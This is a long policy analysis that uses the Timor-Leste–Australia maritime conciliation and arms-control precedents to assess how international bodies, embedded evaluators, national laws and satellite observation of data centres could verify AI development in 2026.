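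Compulsory conciliation was a compromise. In 1974 nine countries, including Australia, proposed that states should be free to keep boundary disputes away from judges. Early drafts would have required those states to accept some other binding procedure instead. Some governments objected to any binding procedure for boundaries, and others objected to any opt-out. By 1979 the chairman of the group negotiating the issue had concluded that compulsory conciliation was the only realistic basis for a deal.

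Annex V therefore provides for a country that agreed to conciliation in principle but resists it in a particular dispute. Each side names two conciliators, and those four choose a chair. If the unwilling side names nobody, the other can ask the UN Secretary-General to fill the places. Under Article 11 of the annex, a country that receives notice must submit to the procedure, and under Article 12 its failure to do so "shall not constitute a bar to the proceedings". Article 13 lets the commission decide any disagreement about its competence, meaning its legal right to hear the case, so a country cannot halt the procedure simply by denying that it applies.

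The commission has 12 months to hear the two sides, make proposals and report. The report records any agreement they reach or, if they don't settle, gives the commission's conclusions on the facts and the law, along with its recommendations. The report is not binding, but Article 298 requires the two sides to negotiate on the basis of it. If those talks also fail, the dispute can go to a court only if both consent.

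Australia therefore risked less than it would have in a lawsuit, because it could not lose any seabed against its will. But if it had stayed away, the commission could still have reported its view of the law to the UN after hearing only from Timor-Leste.

### The argument over competence

Timor-Leste gave notice of conciliation on 11 April 2016. Australia named its two conciliators three weeks later, and Peter Taksøe-Jensen, a Danish ambassador, became chair in June. Rosalie Balkin of Australia was the only one of the five commissioners from either country, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Conciliation Commission issues Report and Recommendations* (2018).

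Australia asked the commission to rule on its competence before doing anything else. Timor-Leste opposed this, but the commission held a hearing at the end of August and decided to deal with the objections first. Australia argued that:

- CMATS barred both countries from starting any proceedings about the boundary.
- The two governments had agreed, in letters they exchanged in 2003, to settle the boundary by negotiation.
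- The dispute was too old, because it arose before the Convention applied between them. Timor-Leste had joined only in 2013.
- The two sides had not held the negotiations that Article 298 requires first.
- Timor-Leste was breaking CMATS by bringing the case, so the commission should not admit it.
- The commission should at least wait for the arbitration over whether CMATS was valid.

On 19 September the commission rejected all of these arguments. The 2003 letters were not an agreement because they were not legally binding, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Hague Court to take up Timor Leste-Australia border dispute* reported. CMATS was binding, but it was an agreement to leave the dispute unsettled, and the Convention's procedures can be displaced only by an agreement to settle a dispute by other means. The dispute also could not predate the Convention, which had been in force since 1994, years before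 Timor-Leste became independent.

This ruling was binding, unlike the commission's final report. The commission also decided that its 12 months would run from the date of the ruling, so that Australia's objections would not use up the time for talks. If the period had started when the commission was formed, it would have ended on 25 June 2017, two months before the two sides reached a deal.

Australia had some reason to feel aggrieved. In 2006, Timor-Leste had accepted a long pause along with a larger share of Greater Sunrise, and now it was trying to end the pause early. But CMATS had an exit clause, and Australia did not dispute that Timor-Leste could use it, so the pause would probably have ended soon anyway.

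Australia had promised to take part in good faith if the commission rejected its objections. After the ruling, its foreign minister accepted the decision and repeated the promise, according to Oil & Gas Journal. The commission later wrote that the eventual agreement would have been impossible if it had not dealt with the objections first. A government that still thinks a procedure is unlawful is unlikely to make concessions in it.

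### Giving up weapons first

Each government told the commission that it distrusted the other on boundaries and resources. In October 2016 the commission met them in Singapore, deliberately away from The Hague, and proposed steps for each to take before the bargaining began. Timor-Leste would drop the arbitration over CMATS and a second one about jurisdiction over a gas pipeline. Australia would commit to negotiating a permanent boundary and withdraw an offer of exploration rights in an area that Timor-Leste claimed. CMATS would end, and both governments would speak optimistically about the talks in public.

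Australia declined to end CMATS jointly, so Timor-Leste gave notice alone, which Australia acknowledged it had the right to do. The two foreign ministers and the commission announced this together on 9 January 2017. They also said the 2002 revenue treaty would continue in its original form, because oil companies were already working under it. Timor-Leste withdrew both arbitrations on 20 January, and CMATS lapsed on 10 April.

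Each side gave up some leverage by taking these steps. Timor-Leste abandoned a case that could have embarrassed Australia over the alleged spying, and Australia lost the treaty it had relied on to avoid boundary talks. The commission thought the steps were useful because both sides lost leverage. Both governments had been keeping the case and the treaty in reserve in case the conciliation failed, and giving them up showed that they wanted it to succeed.

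### Separate meetings and an informal paper

The commission usually met one government at a time. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the most important discussions would not have taken place with both sides in the room. The commission kept no formal record of the meetings, and each government decided what the other could see. Neither government could use anything said during the conciliation in a later court case, and the conciliators could not act as arbitrators, lawyers or witnesses in such a case.

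In December 2016 the two governments exchanged statements of their legal positions, each no longer than 30 pages. The commission then sent each government a private paper restating that government's concerns and asked whether it had understood them correctly. By early March the commission had decided that further legal debate would only harden the two positions.

At a session in Washington later that month, the commission gave both sides a non-paper (an informal, non-binding document) with a sketch map of a possible boundary, which ran partly through Greater Sunrise. Both governments disliked the paper, as the commission had expected, but they now had a possible settlement to discuss.

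The commission told Timor-Leste and Australia that neither opening position was entirely convincing. It thought the median line would need some adjustment, but that Timor-Leste's rights did not stop at the edges of the old joint area. It could see no compromise that gave either country sole control of Greater Sunrise.

Australia's delegation may not have had the authority to negotiate on these terms, so the commission asked it to check with its ministers. In May Taksøe-Jensen went to Canberra to see the foreign minister and the attorney-general. On 1 June Australia told the commission that its delegation could now work from the informal paper.

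In June and July the talks turned to how the two countries might run Greater Sunrise together. Timor-Leste took part without giving up its boundary claim. The two countries turned out to disagree much less about managing the field than about owning it, and Australia was content for Timor-Leste's petroleum regulator to handle daily oversight.

In July Australia also told the commission where it could be flexible. Taksøe-Jensen and Abdul Koroma, one of the conciliators Timor-Leste had chosen, then spent four days in Timor-Leste and met the president, the prime minister and other senior politicians. Timor-Leste's leaders described a package they could accept. The commission called these meetings a breakthrough.

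### The package of 30 August 2017

The commission put a complete proposal to both governments in Copenhagen on 30 August, and they had confirmed their agreement by 1 September. These were the main terms:

- **The southern boundary** would run partly along the median line and partly to the north of it, closer to Timor.
- **The eastern and western boundaries** would lie outside the old joint area, which gave Timor-Leste more seabed. Parts of them would shift in future, once certain fields ran dry and Timor-Leste had agreed its own seabed boundary with Indonesia.
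- **Greater Sunrise** would come under joint control. Timor-Leste would get 70% of the revenue from extracting the gas if a pipeline took it to Timor-Leste, and 80% if the pipeline went to Australia.
- **Other fields in the old joint area** would pay all their future revenue to Timor-Leste.

The two percentages for Greater Sunrise let the governments avoid resolving their disagreement over how much a country gains from having the processing plant on its soil. An earlier field, Bayu-Undan, had sent its gas to a plant in Darwin, in northern Australia. By early 2017 the field had earned Timor-Leste about $23.5 billion in direct revenue and Australia about $2.4 billion. Timor-Leste calculated that Australia had nevertheless received 55% of the total benefit, counting taxes on the plant and the wider effect on Darwin's economy. Australia disputed the method. The commission found neither side's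 economics fully convincing, and the governments eventually settled on a difference of ten percentage points without agreeing on the figures behind it.

Timor-Leste and Australia agreed the text of a treaty in October 2017 and signed it at the UN in New York on 6 March 2018. The preamble states that the treaty leaves each side's legal position intact, so neither had to admit it had been wrong about the Timor Trough.

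### How much was the commission's doing?

The commission says in its final report that the early work on trust helped, as did its own readiness to propose ideas and constant informal contact, including late-night conversations and text messages. It also found it essential to address more than the boundary. Timor-Leste had asked only for help with the boundary, but both governments' views on it depended on the gas underneath. A court would have had much less freedom to deal with revenue and pipelines.

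The commission admits that the dispute was "ripe for resolution". Both governments preferred a settlement to the existing situation, and a deal could meet the main interests of each. Australia wanted a stable neighbour and a better relationship with it. Petroleum money supplied 82% of Timor-Leste's government budget in 2016, while Australia could give up its share of the revenue without much difficulty. A government with more to lose could have attended the same meetings and rejected every proposal.

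Still, the conciliation probably made a large difference. The two countries had met about a permanent boundary in 2003 and 2004 but postponed it. According to Marine Link, Australia had resisted negotiating one before 2056. Timor-Leste started the conciliation partly because it had no other options, and it had a deal within a year of the ruling on competence.

### The pipeline

The two governments did not settle where the gas from Greater Sunrise would go. Timor-Leste wanted a pipeline to a new plant at Beaço, on its south coast, where it hoped to build an industry. The companies holding the licence (ConocoPhillips, Woodside, Shell and Osaka Gas) wanted to use the existing plant in Darwin and said nothing else was commercially viable. Australia said it had no preference, though it doubted the Timorese plan would be profitable.

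The August package set a deadline of 15 December 2017 for this decision, because the Darwin plant might soon be committed to another gas field. Timor-Leste and the companies spent the autumn promoting their own plans. The commission then hired an oil and gas expert, extended the deadline to 1 March and asked Timor-Leste and the companies what it would take to make each other's plans work. On 23 February it gave the two governments a comparison of the plans, along with draft agreements for each plan and for the case where they chose neither. Five days later Timor-Leste said it was not in a position to decide.

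Australia had been unwilling to make a deal on Greater Sunrise without knowing how the gas would be developed, but it signed the treaty anyway. The pipeline question was still unresolved when the commission finished its work in May 2018.

The companies were not parties to the Convention, and Annex V gave the commission no power over them. They came to the meetings because they wanted to develop the field, but they did not have to pay for a plant they thought would lose money. AI companies would be in much the same position under a conciliation clause between governments.

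### When the other side stays away

Australia took part throughout, so the case did not test what happens under Annex V when a government refuses to take part. Palestine's complaint against Israel is more informative on this point, although it arose under a different treaty, the 1965 convention against racial discrimination. Israel had rejected the clause that lets the International Court of Justice hear disputes under that convention. But any member can complain about another to the convention's expert committee, and a complaint can lead to conciliation. If the two states cannot agree on the conciliators, the committee elects them from its own members.

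Palestine complained in April 2018. Israel replied that it did not recognise Palestine as a state and had no treaty relations with it. The committee decided in 2019 that it could hear the complaint anyway, and conciliation followed, but Israel did not cooperate. The conciliators could still make findings and recommendations, as conciliators can under Annex V, but they could not bring about a settlement when only one government was talking to them.

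China's absence from the South China Sea arbitration is a harder test, because an arbitration produces a binding award. The Philippines started the case in January 2013 under Annex VII of the Convention on the Law of the Sea. China had opted out of boundary cases in 2006, much as Australia had done. Conciliation would not have helped much either, because a boundary there depends largely on who owns the islands, and Annex V conciliation does not cover such disputes. The Philippines instead asked the tribunal whether China's claim to historic rights was compatible with the Convention, and what rights to the surrounding sea the rocks and reefs could generate.

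China refused to name an arbitrator or attend the hearings. Under Annex VII, as under Annex V, one side's absence does not stop the case, but the tribunal must satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law. The president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a separate court, appointed the missing arbitrators. The arbitral tribunal treated China's published position paper as an objection to jurisdiction and appointed its own experts. In July 2016 it ruled largely in favour of the Philippines. China called the award "null and void" and has never accepted it.

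Timor-Leste never got a ruling on where its boundary should be, but it has a boundary that Australia accepts, while the Philippines has a binding award that China ignores. The choice of procedure explains only part of this difference, because China also had more at stake than Australia and more power to ignore its neighbour.

The award against China may have helped Timor-Leste. Australia publicly urged China to respect the award only weeks before Australia's own hearing in The Hague, and it would have looked hypocritical if it had then boycotted a procedure under the same Convention. The commission does not mention this in its report, so how much it influenced Australia is a guess.

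### A court that nobody has used

A right to start conciliation has no effect unless governments use it. The OSCE, whose monitors had to leave Ukraine in 2022, has a Court of Conciliation and Arbitration in Geneva, set up under a separate convention that took effect in 1994. More than 30 states have joined the convention, but none has ever brought a case, even though any of them can start conciliation against another without that state's agreement at the time. Arbitration needs the consent of both states.

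Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States never joined, so the court cannot deal with many of the region's most serious disputes. Member states may be unwilling to offend a neighbour by taking a formal step against it, which is also a likely reason no government has requested a challenge inspection for chemical weapons. Timor-Leste had less to lose, because its relations with Australia were already poor and it had tried negotiation, arbitration and the International Court of Justice.

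The Convention on the Law of the Sea obliged Australia to submit to the conciliation and to accept the commission's ruling on competence. Australia could reject everything after that, including the informal paper, the extra time and the treaty. Even the compulsory part depended on consent, because Australia had accepted Annex V when it joined the Convention in 1994. Soviet Russia had accepted nothing comparable before the dispute over Eastern Carelia. Timor-Leste could not have started the same process against the United States, which has never joined the Convention.

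## The AI bodies that exist in 2026 and whose consent they rest on

Timor-Leste could bring Australia into conciliation because both had joined a treaty that provided for it. The United States and China have not accepted any such procedure for AI. Since 2025 governments have created two main international bodies for AI, a UN panel of scientists and an organisation based in Shanghai, and neither has inspectors. A few evaluators have the closest view of frontier AI of any outsiders, and they work inside American companies at the companies' invitation.

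### The UN's panel of scientists

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the Assembly adopted the resolution creating them by consensus. The United States forced a vote on a different resolution that morning but let this one pass without a vote.

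The United States objected six months later, on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's 40 members from a list drawn up by the Secretary-General. It asked for a recorded vote, and according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated.

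The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said that the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

The panel's members serve as individuals until February 2029 and must publish an annual report that brings together and analyses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel has no power to regulate, and its members have no right to enter a data centre, test an unreleased model or demand a company's records.

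The American objection makes more sense as a worry about what the panel might become. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, interviewed Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies. Oweke said a review in 2027 or 2028 could "potentially give it more teeth" to work on norms and principles. He also thought any UN role beyond hosting discussions would depend on winning over the American government, which he called "an extremely uphill task".

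The panel presented its first report in July 2026 at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, which drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. American opposition did not stop the panel from working, because it needs only published research, much of which comes from American companies and universities. The opposition would matter far more if the panel wanted to know about those companies' unreleased models.

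American companies don't have to follow their government's line on the UN. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* noted that Trump administration officials and the leaders of the American frontier developers were missing from that summer's AI for Good summit, which the UN's telecommunications agency hosted. But the agency's new AI commission has more than 40 founding members, including figures from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These companies could volunteer information to a UN body that Washington dislikes, although no UN body can require them to. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few companies and their home governments can slow the technology down.

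### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own international AI body in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The United States did not sign. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*). By November, China counted 38 founding members.

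WAICO cannot inspect anyone. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who went through the agreement article by article, reports that Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions. It is to:

- match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it
- help members to build up their own AI skills and capacity
- coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards
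- encourage scientific cooperation and open-source AI
- promote global governance of AI in line with the UN's work
- cooperate with other international organisations.

Monitoring and inspection are not on the list, but Article 2 gives WAICO the purpose of addressing AI's risks collectively, and a determined majority might try to use that purpose to justify adding them. Every member sits on the Council, which decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by two thirds of the members present and voting. The Council can also create subsidiary bodies. In theory, then, the members could outvote China and set up a monitoring office, much as the OPCW's members outvoted Russia over Syria.

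In practice, a WAICO monitoring office would have no rule to check, because WAICO's members have not promised to limit anything. The OPCW's majority relied on a treaty that bans chemical weapons and already provides for verification. A WAICO member that disliked the new office could also leave the organisation with a year's notice.

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that a foreign ministry spokesman said three days later that China was the first country to ratify and that work on setting up the organisation was continuing. WAICO therefore needed two more ratifications before it could legally exist. Any two other signatories can supply them, whereas any one of the states named in the nuclear test ban treaty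 can keep it out of force by not ratifying. Magliveras warns, though, that an organisation with only a handful of members would hardly deserve the name.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), which appeared a week after the signing, proposes a much stronger WAICO that could set binding safety standards and monitor whether members comply. States would first join a general treaty and accept stricter duties later through separate protocols, one of which would create a facility for evaluating frontier models. Members would have to consent to far more than they have so far.

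The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) mostly offers its members things they want. China's president, Xi Jinping, has promised developing countries AI training, regional cooperation centres and a weather warning system. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO mainly gives a formal structure to work China was already doing with individual countries. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 takes it more seriously, and expects China to use it to make its own approach to AI look normal by training officials and setting technical standards that members then promote elsewhere.

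On either view, WAICO can do most of its work without the United States. It would learn nothing about unreleased American models, but the agreement gives it no right to examine Chinese ones either.

The American government has joined some international talks on AI. On 2 September 2026 innovation ministers from the Group of 20 large economies, including China's, agreed a statement on emerging technologies that supported "pro-innovation" policy and workforce development. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the statement as the Trump administration's answer to WAICO. The United States and China had also agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. Both governments seem willing to talk where they can control what they agree to, but admitting inspectors would be a much bigger concession.

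### Evaluators inside the companies

Neither body can enter an AI company, so the most detailed outside checks come from private organisations. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor to whom an AI company has given continuing internal access. Earlier evaluators often received a model shortly before its release and had limited time to test it. An embedded evaluator can follow a model for longer and may learn how the company uses it internally.

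*An update on independent evaluators*, which Anthropic published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. METR is an American non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

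OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agrees its scope with OpenAI and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the reports and ask an assessor to delay publication.

This access is valuable because, while a satellite can show that a data centre is using more power, someone has to be inside the company to ask why a model failed a safety test or whether staff are already using it. Evaluators can also compare what a company says publicly with what they see. If Anthropic cannot veto a report, METR can publish a conclusion that embarrasses Anthropic, which a paid consultant usually cannot do. The reports may also help the UN panel, which reviews existing research, including published evaluations.

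The companies also limit what outsiders can see. OpenAI's assessors have to work within the agreed scope, which may leave out the projects that would worry an outsider most. The inspectors at Yongbyon in North Korea had a similar difficulty because they could check only the listed facilities. A company has good reasons to redact details that would help a competitor or a hacker, but readers cannot easily tell whether a redacted paragraph contained a trade secret or an awkward result.

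A company can also stop inviting the evaluators. METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to have them. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners, whom regulators station inside large banks, but American law lets federal examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs, and the bank cannot make them leave. If Anthropic changed its mind, it might have to give notice or face bad publicity, but it would not be defying a regulator.

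Evaluators may therefore have a reason to soften their criticism, because those who publish a harsh report risk losing the access they need to write the next one. METR is somewhat protected because it works in both companies and could tell the public if either shut it out. That protection weakens as its choice of hosts shrinks. A company is also most likely to withdraw access when it has something serious to hide or is rushing to keep up with a rival, which is when outside scrutiny would be most useful.

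Access that a company can withdraw is still useful. The inspectors at Yongbyon stayed for eight years on no firmer basis. Evaluators keep what they have learned after they leave, and a company that suddenly removed them would give everyone else a reason to ask why. But such an arrangement can't support a treaty, because other governments would want assurance that the checks would continue after they accepted limits on their own AI programmes.

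In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation covering risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the frontier companies. The legislation would also let the government block risky training. If Congress passed such a law, evaluators would no longer depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine.

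### What a government can order

Unlike METR, governments don't need a company's agreement. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argued in Lawfare that companies now faced licensing in practice.

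Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. They are a blunt way to supervise AI. The order to Anthropic kept customers from using two models for nearly three weeks. An export restriction does not in itself let the government inspect a company's premises or learn how it trained its model, but it gives companies a strong reason to cooperate when officials ask for "voluntary" access.

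China has more explicit inspection powers. Its Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, let the authorities inspect AI services available to the Chinese public. Article 19 requires a provider to explain where its training data came from, how much it used, how people labelled it and how its algorithms work, and to give inspectors whatever technical help they need. The Measures do not apply to research and development that a company has not turned into a public service, so this power would not apply to a model that a developer kept for its own use. The Chinese government does have other ways to put pressure on a company.

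The European Union can also examine models made by companies based elsewhere. Article 92 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't show that the developer follows the rules, or if the model may pose a serious risk across the Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company that refuses. These powers took effect in August 2026.

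The EU can therefore evaluate a model that an American company offers in Europe, even though the United States never joined the EU or approved its AI Act. The company can avoid this by leaving the European market, but that would be expensive. EU officials still cannot enter data centres in the United States. Of all the arrangements in force, the EU's comes closest to an international AI inspectorate with real powers, and it rests on the consent of the 27 member states.

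A government can also stop a company from admitting outsiders. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Anthropic might therefore need a licence to show international inspectors the inner workings of a controlled model. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. An international AI inspectorate would be neither, but a Chinese developer would probably not risk opening its files to inspectors without asking the government first.

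So a company's consent may be enough for a visit that its government doesn't mind, but it would be a poor basis for inspections that the government opposed.

### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty binds the states that join it. Companies are not parties, and an international inspector normally has no direct legal power over their staff or buildings. States therefore promise each other to pass laws that their companies must obey.

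The Chemical Weapons Convention has to cover private industry as well as armies, because many ordinary factories make or use chemicals that could also go into weapons. Under Article VII each member must forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything that the treaty forbids the state to do. It must also set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW. Companies that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts report to their government, which passes the declarations to the OPCW. The OPCW then chooses which plants to visit and notifies the government, which must ensure that the inspectors can enter.

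Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, American officials first ask a plant's owner for permission to inspect. The owner's consent makes the visit quicker and friendlier, but if the owner refuses, officials can apply to a judge for a warrant to go ahead without it. Anyone who wilfully blocks a lawful inspection can face penalties. In the years before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out more than 200 industry inspections a year worldwide.

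Companies still had some influence over the rules. The main American chemical industry association took part in the discussions before the treaty and lobbied the Senate to ratify it. It preferred predictable inspections, with protection for trade secrets, to being shut out of foreign markets. AI companies could play a similar part. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all supported slowing AI development in September 2026, though Stokel-Walker notes that Altman, Hassabis and Musk did not help work out the details. Their support would make a law easier to pass, and the law would still bind them if they later regretted it.

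National law can also weaken what a state has promised. The Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the American implementing law until October 1998, and OPCW inspectors did not start visiting American commercial plants until 2000. Three years would be a very long delay for AI. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the Convention does not contain. This has not prevented routine visits, because most chemical plants have little to do with national security, but a president could argue that inspecting almost any frontier AI developer might threaten it.

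The first international AI treaty, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), leaves governments even more discretion. It aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and states outside Europe can join it. Members must deal with the risks from private companies' AI, but each can either apply the treaty's principles to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Members must also set up or designate national bodies to oversee compliance. The treaty creates no international inspectors, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Even so, Magliveras reported in August 2026 that no state had ratified it.

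An AI inspectorate on the chemical model would need more from its members. Each would have to require its developers and data-centre owners to declare their chips and large training runs, and give inspectors legal access when an owner refused. Because AI companies work across borders, one government's consent would often not be enough. Suppose an American developer rented chips in a data centre in Norway. If Norway joined the treaty, Norwegian law could let inspectors into the building and make the owner hand over its records. But the developer might keep its engineers and the rest of its records in California, where the inspectors could not go unless the United States had joined too.

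## What can be seen of AI development without the owner's consent

Inspectors who can't enter a developer's offices can still learn something about its work from outside. Satellites can photograph data centres without anyone's consent. Chip makers and cloud companies could report where chips are and who uses them if they agreed to or their governments ordered them to. Only the owner of a data centre can let outsiders count the chips, read the logs or test a model.

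States can use national technical means, such as satellites and seismic sensors, without anyone's agreement. Computing produces no seismic signal, but it uses a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat that the owner has to release somewhere.

### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch AI, the research group that tracks chip ownership, also keeps a public database of large AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers start with news stories, company announcements and building permits, then look for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

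Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment is the best guide to size. Researchers count the units, then count and measure the fans. They then estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and from that they work out how much power the computers can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit document implied.

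Other estimates are rougher. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's figure, although Epoch AI believes its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

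The researchers therefore check satellite images against other records. Their six sources for the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and they settled on 147 MW. But several of the best records exist only because American local governments publish permits and companies like to announce their plans. A government that wanted secrecy could stop both. Epoch AI also uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a site is running, but a drone can't lawfully fly over another country without its permission. Satellites can lawfully do so, and Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images promising for finding concealed data centres because the heat is difficult to mask.

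The method works in China, at least for a site that its owner has not tried to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines satellite images with company disclosures and information about which chips Huawei could get. It estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 170 MW of power for its computers. The data centre has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

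By 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably unreported ones below 100 MW. A government with its own satellites and spies should be able to do better, and so can companies with money to spend. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells them a similar model.

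### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each able to do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly what an H100 can do in a common format for training. The developer trains a model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their maximum speed. The total is:

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

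That is about 35 times what Wasil and colleagues estimated for the most powerful systems of 2024.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 MW. The rest of the computing equipment raises this by a factor of about 1.74, to 122 MW, if the site resembles the Nvidia system that Epoch AI uses as a reference. Cooling and other losses typically add another 20% to 40%, so the whole site would need roughly 146 to 171 MW at its peak.

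An outside observer could easily find a site that large. From the cooling equipment, the observer might estimate that the computers use between 87 and 171 MW, allowing for the usual error. That would mean 70,000 to 140,000 chips if the observer guessed the chip type correctly. Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. A wrong guess matters because newer chips do more work with the same power. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but the record for power has doubled only about every ten. At those rates, computing capacity per megawatt at the largest sites grows by about a third every ten months.

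The observer could not see what the chips were doing. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as a place that may be used to experiment on, train or deploy models, and these uses look the same from above. The 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could have gone into training one very large model or several smaller ones, or into answering customers' questions. The developer's identity may also be uncertain, since cloud companies often keep secret which customer is using which site.

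If a treaty limited training runs to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, this site could pass the limit in 29 days without any change to the building. The site is small by 2026 standards. Colossus 2 has nearly twelve times the capacity, if Epoch AI's comparison with Horinger is right, so it could do the same 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about nine days. Developers need a year or more to turn empty land into a data centre of this kind. Outsiders can therefore see well in advance that somebody will be able to train a large model, but they get almost no warning that the training has begun.

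Detection gets harder if a developer spreads the work over many sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* deliberately assumes that developers will be able to train a model across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. Ten sites of 10,000 chips would each need about 15 MW, well below the size at which Epoch AI starts to miss sites. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret buildings.

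### Other evidence that nobody has to permit

Satellites are only one of the methods that work without the observed state's approval. The others depend on records or people:

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity data | A site or region using more power than its known industry explains | What the power is for; small sites |
| Customs records | A sudden rise in imports of AI chips or their components | Chips made at home; where imports go next |
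| Financial records | Large purchases of hardware, and who paid | Who is behind the buyer |
| Whistleblowers | What a developer is training, and for what purpose | Whether anyone will talk, and whether they are right |
| Spying | Potentially anything, including secret sites | Proof that other governments can check |

Most of these methods have been useful elsewhere. Wasil and colleagues point out that economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth figures were too high. The same comparison could reveal a large undeclared data centre, but very little about a single training run.

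Whistleblowers and spies are the only sources in the table that could tell outsiders which model a developer is training. American financial regulators have shown that rewards can bring people forward. They paid a total of $83 million to three people who reported that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. American law protected those three, but an engineer in a country that treats its AI project as a state secret could go to prison, and so could the engineer's relatives. The same danger led the UN inquiry on North Korea to turn some witnesses away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also notes that a whistleblower programme works less well when only a few loyal people know about the violation.

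A state can spy without anyone's agreement, but it may be unable to publish what it finds without exposing its source. Other governments then have to take its word, as they do with many of the claims in the reports on North Korean sanctions. In their Oxford study, Harack, Trager and colleagues treat outside observation as an important check on what states declare. Satellites and spies make it riskier for a state to leave a site off its declared list.

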